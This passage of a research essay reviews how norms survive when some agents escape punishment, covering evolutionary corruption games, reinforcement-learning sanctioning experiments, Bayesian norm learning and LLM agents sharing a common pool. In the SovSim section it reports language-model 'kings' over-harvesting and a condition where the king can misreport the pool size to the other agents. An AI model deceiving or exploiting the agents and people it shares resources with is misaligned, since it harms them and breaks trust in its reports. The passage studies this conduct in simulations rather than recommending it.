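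The reform works only if there are enough honest punishers to take over. Once the corrupt punishers are gone, a defector earns 4 − 5*h*, where *h* is the share of honest punishers among the remaining agents. The others earn about 2, so defection spreads unless *h* is more than about 40%. A group that removes its enforcers' exemption would be wise to recruit honest replacements first.

Starting with agents that simply cooperate doesn't help either. In the simulations, populations that began close to universal cooperation ended in corruption or universal defection, never in the honest order. A designer who fills a platform with cooperative agents that never punish would start under similar conditions.

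An established honest order is much more robust. It survives a large gap between *p* and *q* if both stay above 2, so a strong agent can face lighter penalties than everyone else without undermining the norm, as long as it does not have impunity. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin acknowledge another weakness. When nobody defects, cooperators that refuse to make the small payment earn as much as honest punishers. They can become common by chance, and if they replace the cooperators that pay, corruption can return. A platform that collected the payment automatically would avoid this problem as long as nobody could evade the payment.

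Whether honest punishers win can also depend on how agents meet. In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated the same four strategies in a public goods game, with no payments to punishers and equal fines for all defectors. Ordinary defectors won when everyone could meet everyone, but honest punishers could win when agents interacted with neighbours and copied the more successful ones, because the punishers formed clusters and held off defectors better than non-punishing cooperators did.

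Corrupt punishers usually died out quickly on the grid. They survived only alongside honest punishers, and only when fines were moderate and punishing took little from the punisher's own payoff. Their fragility without an exemption suggests that the exemption is the main reason they survive in the corruption game.

Competition between groups might also favour one order over another. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin expect honest groups to outcompete corrupt ones, because members of honest groups earn more. But Makowsky and Smaldino (2015), in *The Evolution of Power and the Divergence of Cooperative Norms*, let groups raid or fight one another and found that as conflict became more frequent, selection increasingly favoured groups that gave members with more resources more influence. In these groups, cooperative members produced the resources and selfish leaders directed the fighting. A group can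 therefore succeed against its rivals even if its leaders don't share its norms, and its success doesn't show that its weaker members are better off.

### When only a few agents are strong

Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues (2018) found a more favourable result for strong punishers in *Hypocrisy and Corruption*. They varied how much individuals differed in power. More powerful individuals could punish more readily and escape punishment more easily. When the differences were large, a powerful selfish minority kept the majority altruistic. When power was more equal, the group as a whole both cooperated and punished.

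This seems to contradict the corruption game, in which a large exemption produces a population of mostly corrupt punishers. The results may differ because strength is easier to acquire in the corruption game. Any agent that copies a corrupt punisher also receives its exemption, so the privileged group grows until its members mostly meet and punish one another. Real strength is often scarcer. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model of fixed power, for example, strategies spread separately among the strong and the weak, and no weak player becomes strong by copying a strong one.

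The corruption game gives a very different result if the number of corrupt punishers cannot grow. In one example, *p* = 5 and *q* = 1 as before, but exactly 40% of agents are corrupt punishers and the rest are weak.

| Behaviour | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Weak agent that cooperates | 0.80 |
| Weak agent that defects | 0.40 |
| Corrupt punisher | 1.93 |

The weak now do best by cooperating, and the population's average payoff is 1.25 instead of −0.75. The strong take more than their share, but the weak are still better off than if everyone defected.

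This works only if punishers make up at least about a third of the population. Below that, a weak agent meets them too rarely and does better to defect. A heavier penalty reduces the number needed. With *p* = 20, a tenth of the population is enough, and cooperators average 1.70. A small group of strong defectors could therefore maintain a norm among the weak while leaving the weak only modestly worse off, much as Eldakar and colleagues found.

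All this depends on the strong losing their exemption when they stop punishing. In the corruption game, an agent that defects without punishing faces the full penalty *p*, however strong it was before. If the strong agents in the example kept their exemption, one that stopped punishing would earn 2.00 instead of 1.93. Each would leave the punishing to the others, and once enough of them had stopped, the weak would defect too. The weak could prevent this by paying punishers about 0.13 per meeting instead of 0.01, which would cover the cost of punishing. An agent that is strong for reasons unrelated to enforcement, such as a larger budget, has no reason to enforce anything unless somebody pays it.

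### When bystanders protect the strong

Weak agents may also disagree about whether to confront a strong one. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) modelled a population in which some actors defend democratic norms, some break them, and others spare the norm-breakers but penalise anyone who confronts them. This third group might dislike conflict or be loyal to the norm-breakers' party. The defenders beat the norm-breakers whenever the third group is absent.

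Bystanders, the third group, can cancel that advantage. In one version of the model, defenders drive out norm-breakers, and bystanders then replace the defenders because they avoid the burden of defence. Norm-breakers return because bystanders do not punish them. The cycle repeats, although in a finite population it stops if one strategy disappears and nothing reintroduces it. In another version, bystanders can also spread among norm-breakers. Depending on how well they do there, all three groups coexist or the defenders disappear.

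Topaz assumes that the people who excuse norm-breaking are largely the same people who penalise those who confront it. Studies support each tendency separately, but nobody has directly tested whether the same people show both. The model also doesn't require every member of the population to be weak or strong, because anyone can adopt any of the three strategies. The same pattern could still arise around a strong AI agent. Agents that depend on it for work might avoid partners that have reported it, so reporting would hurt the reporter more than the deterrence condition alone suggests.

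### Do AI agents copy what succeeds?

The corruption game and Topaz's model both assume that strategies with higher payoffs spread. Something similar could happen among AI agents in at least two ways. The agents might learn from their own rewards, or people might replace less successful agents with copies of more successful ones.

The assumption has some mathematical support for learning agents. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) derives an equation for how the behaviour of a learning population changes. This equation is very similar to the replicator equation, with the same basic tendency but differences in how random variation enters. The corruption game may therefore be a reasonable first approximation for reinforcement-learning agents that keep adjusting to one another.

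The corruption game should not be used to predict what a language-model agent that stays fixed after deployment will do in its next encounter, because such an agent does not undergo selection. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared five language models, which were not under selection, with a simulated finite population in which strategies spread by imitation. As the stakes rose, the language models taken together became more cooperative, while defection became more dominant in the simulated population.

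Selection could still act on which agents people use. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) treats whole language models as competing strategies and calculates which of five would prevail if payoffs determined which ones were kept or imitated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote strategies under either a selfish or a collective instruction. Each user compared payoffs with a random peer and was more likely to copy the peer's model and instruction if the peer had done better.

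| Public goods game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective instruction at the end | 40% | 11% |
| Welfare, from worst possible (0%) to best (100%) | 65% | 4% |

Small groups did better probably because some of them consisted entirely of collective assistants. These assistants earned a lot, so other users copied them. Groups of 64 are almost never all collective, and the selfish assistants in them usually earn more than the collective ones.

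Willis and colleagues did not include punishment or unequal power, so their simulation cannot show whether exempt punishers would help. They also assumed that users copy success, and left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. Their simulation does show that a mixed set of assistants could end up mostly selfish if users behave this way and the groups are large. It also raises the possibility that users may copy a strong agent's behaviour without acquiring its strength, a problem the corruption game leaves out.

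If an assistant escapes punishment because it runs on a better model, anyone who can buy that model can gain the same advantage. The number of exempt agents could then grow until they mostly harm one another, as in the corrupt order at *q* = 1. If the exemption comes from a role, such as moderating a marketplace, the operator can limit how many agents hold it and withdraw it from any that stop enforcing the rules. Corrupt punishers are therefore more likely to benefit the weak when the exemption comes from a role. But an operator who can withdraw the exemption could also require the moderator to follow the rules.

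## What do learning agents conclude when some violations go unpunished?

In the corruption game, agents already know the rule and what they risk by breaking it. Learning agents have to work out both from experience. An agent that sees a strong agent break the rule unpunished could conclude that strong agents are exempt, that the rule no longer binds anyone, or that the others missed the violation. Weak agents still have a reason to cooperate under a two-tier rule that exempts only the strong, but they will start to defect too if they conclude that the rule binds no one.

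The agents' conclusions depend on how they learn. Researchers have built agents that learn only from their own rewards and agents that also learn from what happens to their neighbours. The main experiments did not include an agent that sanctions could not hurt, so the best available way to predict what one would do is to look at how each kind of learner works.

### Learning to punish by trial and error

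In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 12 reinforcement-learning agents. In each 1,000-step episode, eight of them searched a grid for berries. A berry was worth 4 points, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. An agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. This delay made it very hard for agents to tell which type was poisonous.

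In some populations, a rule therefore prohibited the poisonous type, and the other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour. Any agent could fire a beam at any other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had changed colour, the shooter received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Populations without the rule never learned to avoid the poison. Those with the rule first stopped firing at innocent agents, then became better at hitting offenders, and only after that ate fewer prohibited berries. This order makes sense because agents that learn from rewards have no reason to obey a rule until others enforce it. After that, even a small risk can deter them, since eating a berry worth 4 points loses points on average if the chance of losing 35 points is above about 11%.

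With a second, pointless rule against eating a harmless berry, agents ate less poison, and groups earned more in the third and fourth tenths of training, though not by the end. Some populations with a single rule relapsed into firing at innocent agents, but none with two rules did. In a later version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the benefit to the extra practice the pointless rule gives agents in learning how to enforce rules in general.

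All the agents in these populations were equally easy to punish. If one were immune instead, an agent that fired at it would lose 20 points and earn nothing. If all offenders looked alike, punishing them would bring a net gain on average only while the immune agent made up less than about 43% of those hit. Its share would grow as the other agents learned to obey, so punishing would become a net loss just as the rule began to work. If the immune agent were recognisable, the others could learn to spare it and keep punishing everyone else, creating a two-tier rule in practice.

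Immunity from punishment might not benefit an agent in this game, however, because the rule protects agents from poisoning themselves and an immune agent would miss the warning. Dasgupta and Musolesi also point out that berries are so plentiful that individual and group interests do not conflict. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents learn to enforce a rule than of whether the rule would survive a strong defector.

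Dasgupta and Musolesi's own experiment does include such a conflict. Five identical agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Partners, outsiders or both could punish, and agents either chose their partners or were paired at random. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each of the six resulting arrangements 20 times.

In the simulation, an agent lost 10 points when it punished another and the target lost 3, but any agent that punished a defector received a bounty. With a bounty of 7 points, punishers lost 3 overall, the agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed in all six arrangements. With a bounty of 12, punishers gained 2, and the agents learned to cooperate in all six. The reinforcement-learning agents thus overcame second-order free-riding only when punishing gave them an immediate net gain.

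A good reputation was not enough to replace the bounty as an incentive to punish. Each agent had a public score that rose by 1 when it cooperated, fell by 1 when it defected, rose by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 3 when it punished a cooperator. Agents that could choose their partners saw these scores but still did not punish at a loss.

Scores like these could also make a corrupt punisher look as good as a cooperator. An agent that defects and then punishes another defector gains 1 point overall, the same as one that cooperates and punishes nobody, so agents that choose partners by score alone could not tell the two apart. They also could not exclude a known defector, because an agent had to play with any partner that selected it.

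The agents also needed to encounter defectors to learn whom to punish. Where only partners could punish, agents punished cooperators and defectors alike in the early episodes. They then learned to target defectors, and cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. By episode 475 they rarely punished anyone, because few agents were defecting. Where outsiders could punish, cooperation spread much sooner, and agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that these agents had seen too few defectors to learn the difference.

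A strong agent that kept defecting would give the others plenty of practice at punishing, but the source of the bounty would affect what they learned. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulation, agents would earn as much by punishing an immune defector as by punishing any other, because the bounty does not come from the target. In the berry game, the bounty comes from the target, so agents would learn to leave the immune agent alone.

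### Learning from everyone's sanctions

An agent that learns only from its own rewards has to try punishing a strong agent to discover that it is immune. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from the whole group's sanctions. Each agent has a classifier, a second neural network that takes a single image of an encounter and predicts whether the group would punish the other agent in it. All the agents receive a record of every encounter in which one agent could have punished another, including whether it did. An agent earns a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and receives a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

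Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In one, 16 agents could replant berry patches in three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Everyone gained if the group settled on one colour, but half the agents preferred red and half green, and planting took time away from eating. Agents turned the colour they had last planted and tended to turn grey after eating, so the others could usually recognise a free-rider. Any agent could use a beam to freeze another within range for 25 steps. If the target was hit again soon afterwards, it was removed for 25 steps and lost 10 points.

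Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers were more likely than groups of ordinary learners to settle on one colour, and they earned more. The results were similar over ten runs of the other game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents with classifiers used the beam at least as often as ordinary learners did, so the improvement came from how they used it. But chance patterns early in training probably led some groups to settle on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

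The agents had different tastes but equal strength, and none was exempt from punishment. The design is still relevant to exemptions because it counts every encounter without punishment as approval. If agents spared a strong defector because they feared it or could not hurt it, the classifiers would learn the same thing as if the group had approved of the defection.

A strong agent could even reverse the norm. Training gives punished and unpunished encounters equal total weight, so each classifier in effect predicts disapproval of whatever agents punish more often than average. Suppose agents punish ordinary free-riders in 10% of encounters and workers in 3%, perhaps by mistake or while competing for berries. If nobody punishes the strong agent, and it accounts for more than 70% of encounters with free-riders, then free-riders as a group are punished less often than workers. The classifiers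 would then predict approval of free-riding and disapproval of work. They could avoid this if the strong agent looked different, but in these games an agent's colour shows only what it has recently done.

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue, the group's earnings rose and then fell. They could not determine why. The classifiers may have learned from stray punishments of cooperators, or forgotten how to treat a behaviour that had disappeared. Freezing the classifiers might also protect an established norm from a strong agent that arrives later, since its unpunished violations could no longer change what they predict. But it would also prevent the agents from learning a better norm.

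Training each agent's classifier on the public record of sanctions improved results more than training it only on the sanctions that agent had observed. In a group with an exempt agent, the same record would make the exemption visible to everyone.

### Inferring the rule

An agent can also compare several possible rules and judge which best explains what it sees. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this in a simulated orchard beside a river. A newcomer considered 68 candidate rules as it watched three experienced agents follow five of them. One of the five required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted.

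The newcomer updates its belief in each candidate by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a rule ∝ old belief × chance of the observed action if the rule holds

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the beliefs are then rescaled into probabilities. After 300 steps, the newcomer had identified an average of 83% of the real rules with at least 95% confidence. But only 32% of the rules it was this sure of were real, and nobody had adopted the rest. It still learned far faster than agents that rely on trial and error, which can need millions of steps.

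One rule required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The newcomer's confidence in this rule averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, the newcomer often concluded that a rule didn't exist when it was only hard to follow. A strong agent's violations could mislead a learner in much the same way.

Their definition of a norm makes this more likely. A rule counts as a norm if the agents as a whole comply with it at least a certain fraction of the time. If one agent in five always breaks a rule that the other four always keep, compliance is 80%. A learner that requires 90% can't accept the rule as a norm for everyone. It could still learn that the rule binds the weak if it also considers rules for particular kinds of agent, such as the rule for cleaners.

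These experiments contained no sanctions. The agents complied because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built them to value compliance. No agent was exempt or stronger than the rest, although their roles gave them different duties. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it.

### An illustration: two unpunished violations

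In this example, which uses invented numbers, a weak agent joins a group and assigns probability 0.8 to "the rule binds everyone", 0.1 to "the rule binds everyone except the strong agent" and 0.1 to "there is no rule". It expects others to punish a violation with probability 0.9 if the rule applies to the violator and 0.1 if it doesn't. The strong agent then breaks the supposed rule twice, and nobody punishes it either time.

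If the rule binds everyone, each unpunished violation had only a 0.1 chance of happening. If the strong agent is exempt or there is no rule, the chance was 0.9. The learner multiplies each belief by these chances:

- binds all: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008
- binds all but the strong agent: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- no rule: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives the second row of the table. The learner is now almost sure that the rule does not bind everyone, but cannot tell whether the strong agent is exempt or there is no rule at all. It then sees others punish a weak agent for the same act. This punishment is nine times as likely if the rule binds weak agents as it is if there is no rule.

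| What the learner has seen | Binds all | Binds all but the strong | No rule | Chance of punishment if the learner breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Two unpunished violations by the strong agent | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Then one punished violation by a weak agent | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The last column shows the learner's own expected risk, which determines whether it cooperates. In the five-agent public goods game, defecting gains 13.6 tokens. Suppose a sanction takes 20. At first the learner expects to lose an average of 16.4 tokens to sanctions if it defects, so it cooperates. After the two unpunished violations, the expected loss falls to 10.4 and it defects. After it sees the weak agent punished, the expected loss rises to 16.5 and it cooperates again. A two-tier rule therefore deters this learner just as well as the universal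 rule it first believed in.

### When do learners drop the rule?

The learner's conclusion depends on the weak agent being punished. If the weak agent had also gone unpunished, the learner's belief that there is no rule would have risen to 0.89. A group that stops punishing weak agents because strong ones go unpunished, perhaps out of a sense of fairness, would therefore teach newcomers that there is no rule.

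If all the weak agents obey the rule, there is no reason to punish them, and the only violations a newcomer sees are the strong agent's. The newcomer then has to learn from the weak agents' compliance. Suppose weak agents pass up a chance to break the rule 90% of the time if it binds them, and 50% of the time if there is no rule. Seeing them pass up four chances favours the two-tier rule over no rule by about 10 to 1, which is slightly stronger evidence than seeing one of them punished.

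Compliance can be ambiguous, however. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models how people infer norms, and in its model both norms and desires can explain an action. An agent that leaves the last apple may be following a rule, or it may not want an apple.

Some learners never consider a two-tier rule, or cannot recognise which agent is strong. Such a learner, with the same starting odds between a universal rule and no rule, would give the universal rule a probability of only 0.09 after the two unpunished violations, rising to 0.47 after seeing the weak agent punished. Each unpunished violation by the strong agent cancels one punishment of the weak, so the learner will drop the rule if the strong agent breaks it more often than the others punish anyone. Giving learners a way to represent exceptions would help, as would having a shared institution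 announce what is punishable and for whom.

An exemption is also more revealing where enforcement is otherwise reliable. If the learner expected others to punish only half of all violations of a real rule, it would still give a probability of 0.55 to "the rule binds all" after the strong agent had broken the rule twice unpunished, because it could attribute the lack of punishment to chance. The example also treats the two violations as separate pieces of evidence. If both went unpunished because the same punisher was absent, the second should count for much less.

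Others can keep the universal rule credible by visibly punishing the strong agent, even if the punishment barely hurts it. If a learner at the last row of the table then sees the strong agent punished, its belief that the rule binds everyone rises from 0.08 to 0.44. A second punishment raises it to 0.88. A fine far too small to deter the strong agent may therefore be worth imposing for its effect on those watching. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likewise holds that a sanction shows everyone who sees or hears of it what the community considers normative. But learners might eventually notice that the strong agent pays its small fines and keeps breaking the rule. They could then come to see the fine as a price for breaking it, and larger fines for weak agents as another kind of two-tier rule.

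Learners can also mislead one another. To keep the calculation manageable, each of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assumes that the others already know the rules for certain. If one learner sees the strong agent go unpunished and breaks the rule to take advantage, others may treat that violation as informed evidence that no rule exists. Their own violations would then persuade still more learners.

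In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation of successive generations, six agents lived for a fixed time, and a newcomer that knew none of the rules replaced each one that died. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties attached to particular roles disappeared even when they lived for 600. Only two agents held each role, so newcomers saw few examples, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway through because they were unsure of it. A two-tier rule has an advantage if most agents are weak, since newcomers will see many agents following it, but they can learn that the strong agent is the only exception only by watching that agent.

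### Learning agents with unequal power

The closest recent experiments with unequal reinforcement-learning agents are by Demir and colleagues, who proposed holding agents with more influence to a higher standard. In one game, ten agents gathered apples and could use a beam to remove each other for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. No agent was immune to the beam, and the high earners lost more when removed because each apple they missed was worth three times as much to them.

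Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended up overharvesting and attacking one another. Demir and colleagues then tried two existing methods that reward agents for equality. The first penalises an agent when its earnings differ from those of others, and it penalised low earners so heavily that they stopped moving. The second encourages agents to keep their earnings level with the rest of the group's, and low earners narrowed the gap by using their beams to remove high earners.

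An agent learning norms from these attacks could draw the wrong conclusion, because it would see the group punish some agents for earning more, whether or not they had overharvested. Under Demir and colleagues' own methods, the gap in how often agents attacked the two types disappeared.

In another version, all the agents earned the same, but five had a beam that covered a larger area. This version is closer to unequal power to punish, and the wider beam might let an agent attack others that could not hit back from where they stood. When agents learned only from their own rewards, those with the wider beam used it more effectively, and the group again fell into conflict. The method that penalises unequal earnings reduced the conflict overall but widened the gap between the two types. With Demir and colleagues' changes, both types behaved much more alike and attacked less often.

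These results show that learning agents respond to differences in strength, and that a badly chosen reward can make those differences matter more. But the experiment had no shared rule with its own sanctions, and agents also used the beam to get rid of competitors, so it cannot show what the agents would have concluded about a norm that one of them broke without being punished.

Learners face an easier task when a central authority publishes the rule. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman simulated players who shared a common resource under a regulator that was also a learning agent. The regulator adjusted the rule to increase the players' total reward, and the players could see the current rule. Players who broke it paid a fine. Harsher fines and more frequent changes to the rule tended to give better results.

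Players in this system never have to guess whether a rule exists. The regulator has no apparent reason to break a rule, because it harvests nothing and earns whatever the players earn in total. Cheang and colleagues described no player as exempt from the fines. If one were, the others would still know the rule, but the regulator might learn to write rules that suit the exempt player. A rule that let one very productive player take almost everything could earn the regulator as much as one that shared the harvest, because its reward depends on the total.

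### What language-model agents notice

Language-model agents may be slower to notice an exemption. NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues, places a newcomer in a community of 6 to 10 agents for 200 steps, during which it has to pick up a hidden rule. Each agent belongs to one of three groups, identified by shirt colour, and some rules treat the groups differently, for example by making the use of a door or seat depend on an agent's group. Newcomers therefore sometimes have to learn something like a two-tier rule.

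In NormGym, an agent that breaks a norm immediately gets a visible red mark, so a newcomer never sees a violation go unpunished. Even with evidence this clear, the models made poor use of what happened to other agents, and training did little to improve this.

Poor learning from others could partly protect a norm from a strong defector. A new agent that ignores what happens to others will not conclude from the strong agent's impunity that the rule is no longer enforced. But it may have to break the rule and be punished to discover that the rule exists. If the group has stopped punishing weak agents by then, the new agent will learn only that it benefits from breaking the rule.

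Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by stating the rule in each agent's instructions, as in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. The other agents then have no reason to doubt that the rule exists when a strong agent breaks it unpunished. They may still learn that nobody enforces it against that agent, but they won't necessarily imitate the violation. For agents that cooperate only to avoid punishment, the next violation by a weak agent matters more, because they can then see whether the rule is still enforced against agents like themselves.

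## What happens to a shared resource when one agent can take as much as it likes?

In the public goods game, a defector can keep only its own tokens, but in a shared stock such as a fishery, one agent may be able to take everything the others leave in it. Such a stock, called a common-pool resource, regrows if its users harvest moderately and collapses if they take too much. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested how people behave when one member of a group has the power to take what the others leave.

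### Bosses and kings

The experiment involved 280 people at two American universities, in 70 anonymous groups of four. Each group played once. In 36 of the groups, the members shared a pool of $120, and each could normally take up to $30. A player kept only a third of what they took, and the four players split whatever was left in the pool. A player who took *z* dollars therefore earned

*z* / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4

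Taking $3 gives a player $1 but reduces each player's share of the pool by 75 cents. The player who takes it gains 25 cents overall, and the group loses $2. A group that takes nothing earns $120 in total, and one that empties the pool earns $40.

In nine groups, the members were equals and all chose at the same time. In eight, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" saw their choices before taking up to the same $30. In the remaining 19, three "peasants" chose first, and a "king" could then take everything left. The king's strength came from moving last and having no limit. Nobody could punish the king, and there was no second round in which to respond.

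Groups of equals earned well over $40. Groups with a boss earned slightly less but left about as much in the pool, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups with a king left significantly less.

On average, each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, so the king found about $70 in the pool and took about $48. These averages imply earnings of about $22 for a king and $11 for a peasant, or $55 for the group. The peasants had taken more than equals did, so some of the damage came before the king moved. The king's choice did not depend significantly on how much the peasants had left.

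The kings' power does not fully explain their behaviour. The other 34 groups played versions with the same possible payoffs, but each player started with $10 of their own and could contribute to a fund that tripled in value. Kings in these groups took an average of 63 cents from the fund, equivalent to taking $30.63 from the common pool instead of $48. Cox and colleagues explain the difference by reciprocity, since a peasant who pays into a fund looks generous, while one who draws on a common pool seems to be taking for themselves, even when the outcome is the same.

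After noticing this contrast, Cox and colleagues doubled the number of groups with kings to check that it was not due to chance. Adding data after seeing a result makes significance tests less reliable, but a later experiment had similar results. In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) found that unequal power also made groups less efficient when they played repeatedly. The effect was again stronger when players took from a common stock, and the powerful player earned more than the others only in those games.

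### From equal agents to unequal ones

The first tests with language-model agents made the agents equals. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit, so the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish die out. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

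OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, preserved the resource for all twelve months in 53.3% of its runs. More than half of the models usually exhausted it within two months. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues also gave groups of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a rule, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Only 33.3% of these groups preserved the resource, although in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer had no more power than the other agents.

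*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) combines this design with the human experiment in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and each round uses the same payoff rule as the human game. After the harvest, the remaining money doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. Starting from a full pool, the agents can therefore take $15 each, or $60 in total, every round without shrinking the pool.

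Borah compared groups of equals with groups led by a boss or a king. In a fourth version, the king also announced the size of the pool before the peasants chose, and could lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. All four agents in a group used the same model.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
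| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Runs that lasted all 12 rounds, out of 55** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

The survival rate was on average 34.5% lower in groups with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower in groups with a king and 87.3% lower in groups with a king who could misreport.

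### A king has reasons to hold back

Unlike the human kings, most of the kings in SovSim acted against their own interests. Suppose the peasants take $15 each. A king that also takes $15 earns $20 that round. If it takes the remaining $75 instead, it earns $25 but gets nothing in later rounds. A king that waits until the last round to empty the pool earns $245 over the whole game, almost ten times as much.

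No other agent can punish the king, but the king still loses if the pool collapses. In terms of the deterrence condition, that loss is far larger than the gain from defecting. SovSim therefore mainly shows what happens when a strong agent fails to look ahead. An agent that could empty one pool and move on to the next would have more to gain by defecting.

The incentive to take more is also weaker than in GovSim, where an agent keeps everything it catches. In SovSim, taking another $12 leaves an agent only $1 better off that round, because it also loses part of its share of the pool. This may be one reason GPT-4o did so much better among equals in SovSim than in GovSim.

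GPT-4o's kings did look ahead. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round and explained that it wanted to encourage the peasants to conserve the pool. The kings typically took moderate amounts until the last round and then about $75, reasoning that there was no future left to protect. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 63.3% of rounds, while their peasants almost never did. The pool survived because the peasants kept restraining themselves, taking about $12 each, which left the king room to take up to $24.

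GPT-4o's kings were much more restrained than human kings, taking $17.40 in the first round while the humans took about $48. Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones because he compares the $17.40 with a human figure of $18.16, which includes only what human kings took beyond $30. GPT-4o's kings also had later rounds to protect, which the human kings did not.

Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved the pool in almost the opposite way. Its peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while its king did so in only one of the twelve rounds. Moving first can give weak agents some power. If each peasant takes $18, for example, the king finds $66 and can take only $6 without shrinking the pool. If it takes $6, it earns $17 that round while each peasant earns $21. It could earn $22 by taking everything, but only once. A king that values future rounds therefore has to take less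 to make up for the peasants' excess, as Gemini's did.

### What a limit on the strong agent changes

A boss also moves last, but it can never take more than $30. Workers can therefore sustain a full pool by taking $10 or less each, even if the boss always takes $30. In practice the limit is $9, because the agents can only take multiples of $3. Peasants have no safe amount, because a king can empty the pool even if they take nothing.

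In GPT-5's groups, the boss took about $30 in every round, twice an equal share, and the workers took about $9 each. The resource lasted the full twelve rounds in all five runs. At these amounts, each worker earns $18.75 a round and the boss earns $25.75, compared with $20 each if all four take $15.

The same thing happened with other models. Bosses running on DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral-Large-3, Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash took more than an equal share in two-thirds to nearly all of the rounds. Their workers seldom did, and the pool survived every run. In these groups, a strong agent could break an equal-sharing rule unpunished without ruining the resource or leading the others to break the rule too.

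Borah compared the boss and king versions directly for six models. The pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In 30 matched pairs of runs, the pool lasted longer with the boss in 22, equally long in 7, and longer with the king in 1. This fits the human experiment, in which a boss did little harm to the pool but a king did a lot.

Borah likens the limit to the graduated sanctions that Elinor Ostrom, who co-authored the human experiment, found in communities that manage shared resources well. The comparison is misleading, because a limit prevents overharvesting instead of punishing it. A limit can therefore work on an agent that nobody can punish, provided that someone can enforce it and that it is low enough for the others to offset the strong agent's harvest by taking less.

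Even a suitable limit does not guarantee that the pool survives. GPT-4o-mini's groups failed in all five runs with a boss. In one first-round example, a worker took $18 and the boss took its full $30. If all three workers take $18, the total harvest is $84, well above the sustainable $60. The workers could have saved the pool by taking less to offset the boss's harvest.

### Two ways to lose the pool

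When one agent can take as much as it likes, a shared resource can collapse because that agent empties it or because the others stop restraining themselves. The remedy depends on the cause. Restraining the unrestricted agent will not help much if the others expect the worst and take all they can, and reassuring the others will not help if that agent takes everything anyway.

For six models, Borah recorded how often the weak agents overharvested and when they first did so. An agent overharvests when it takes more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest. That share is $15 when the pool is full, and it shrinks as the pool shrinks.

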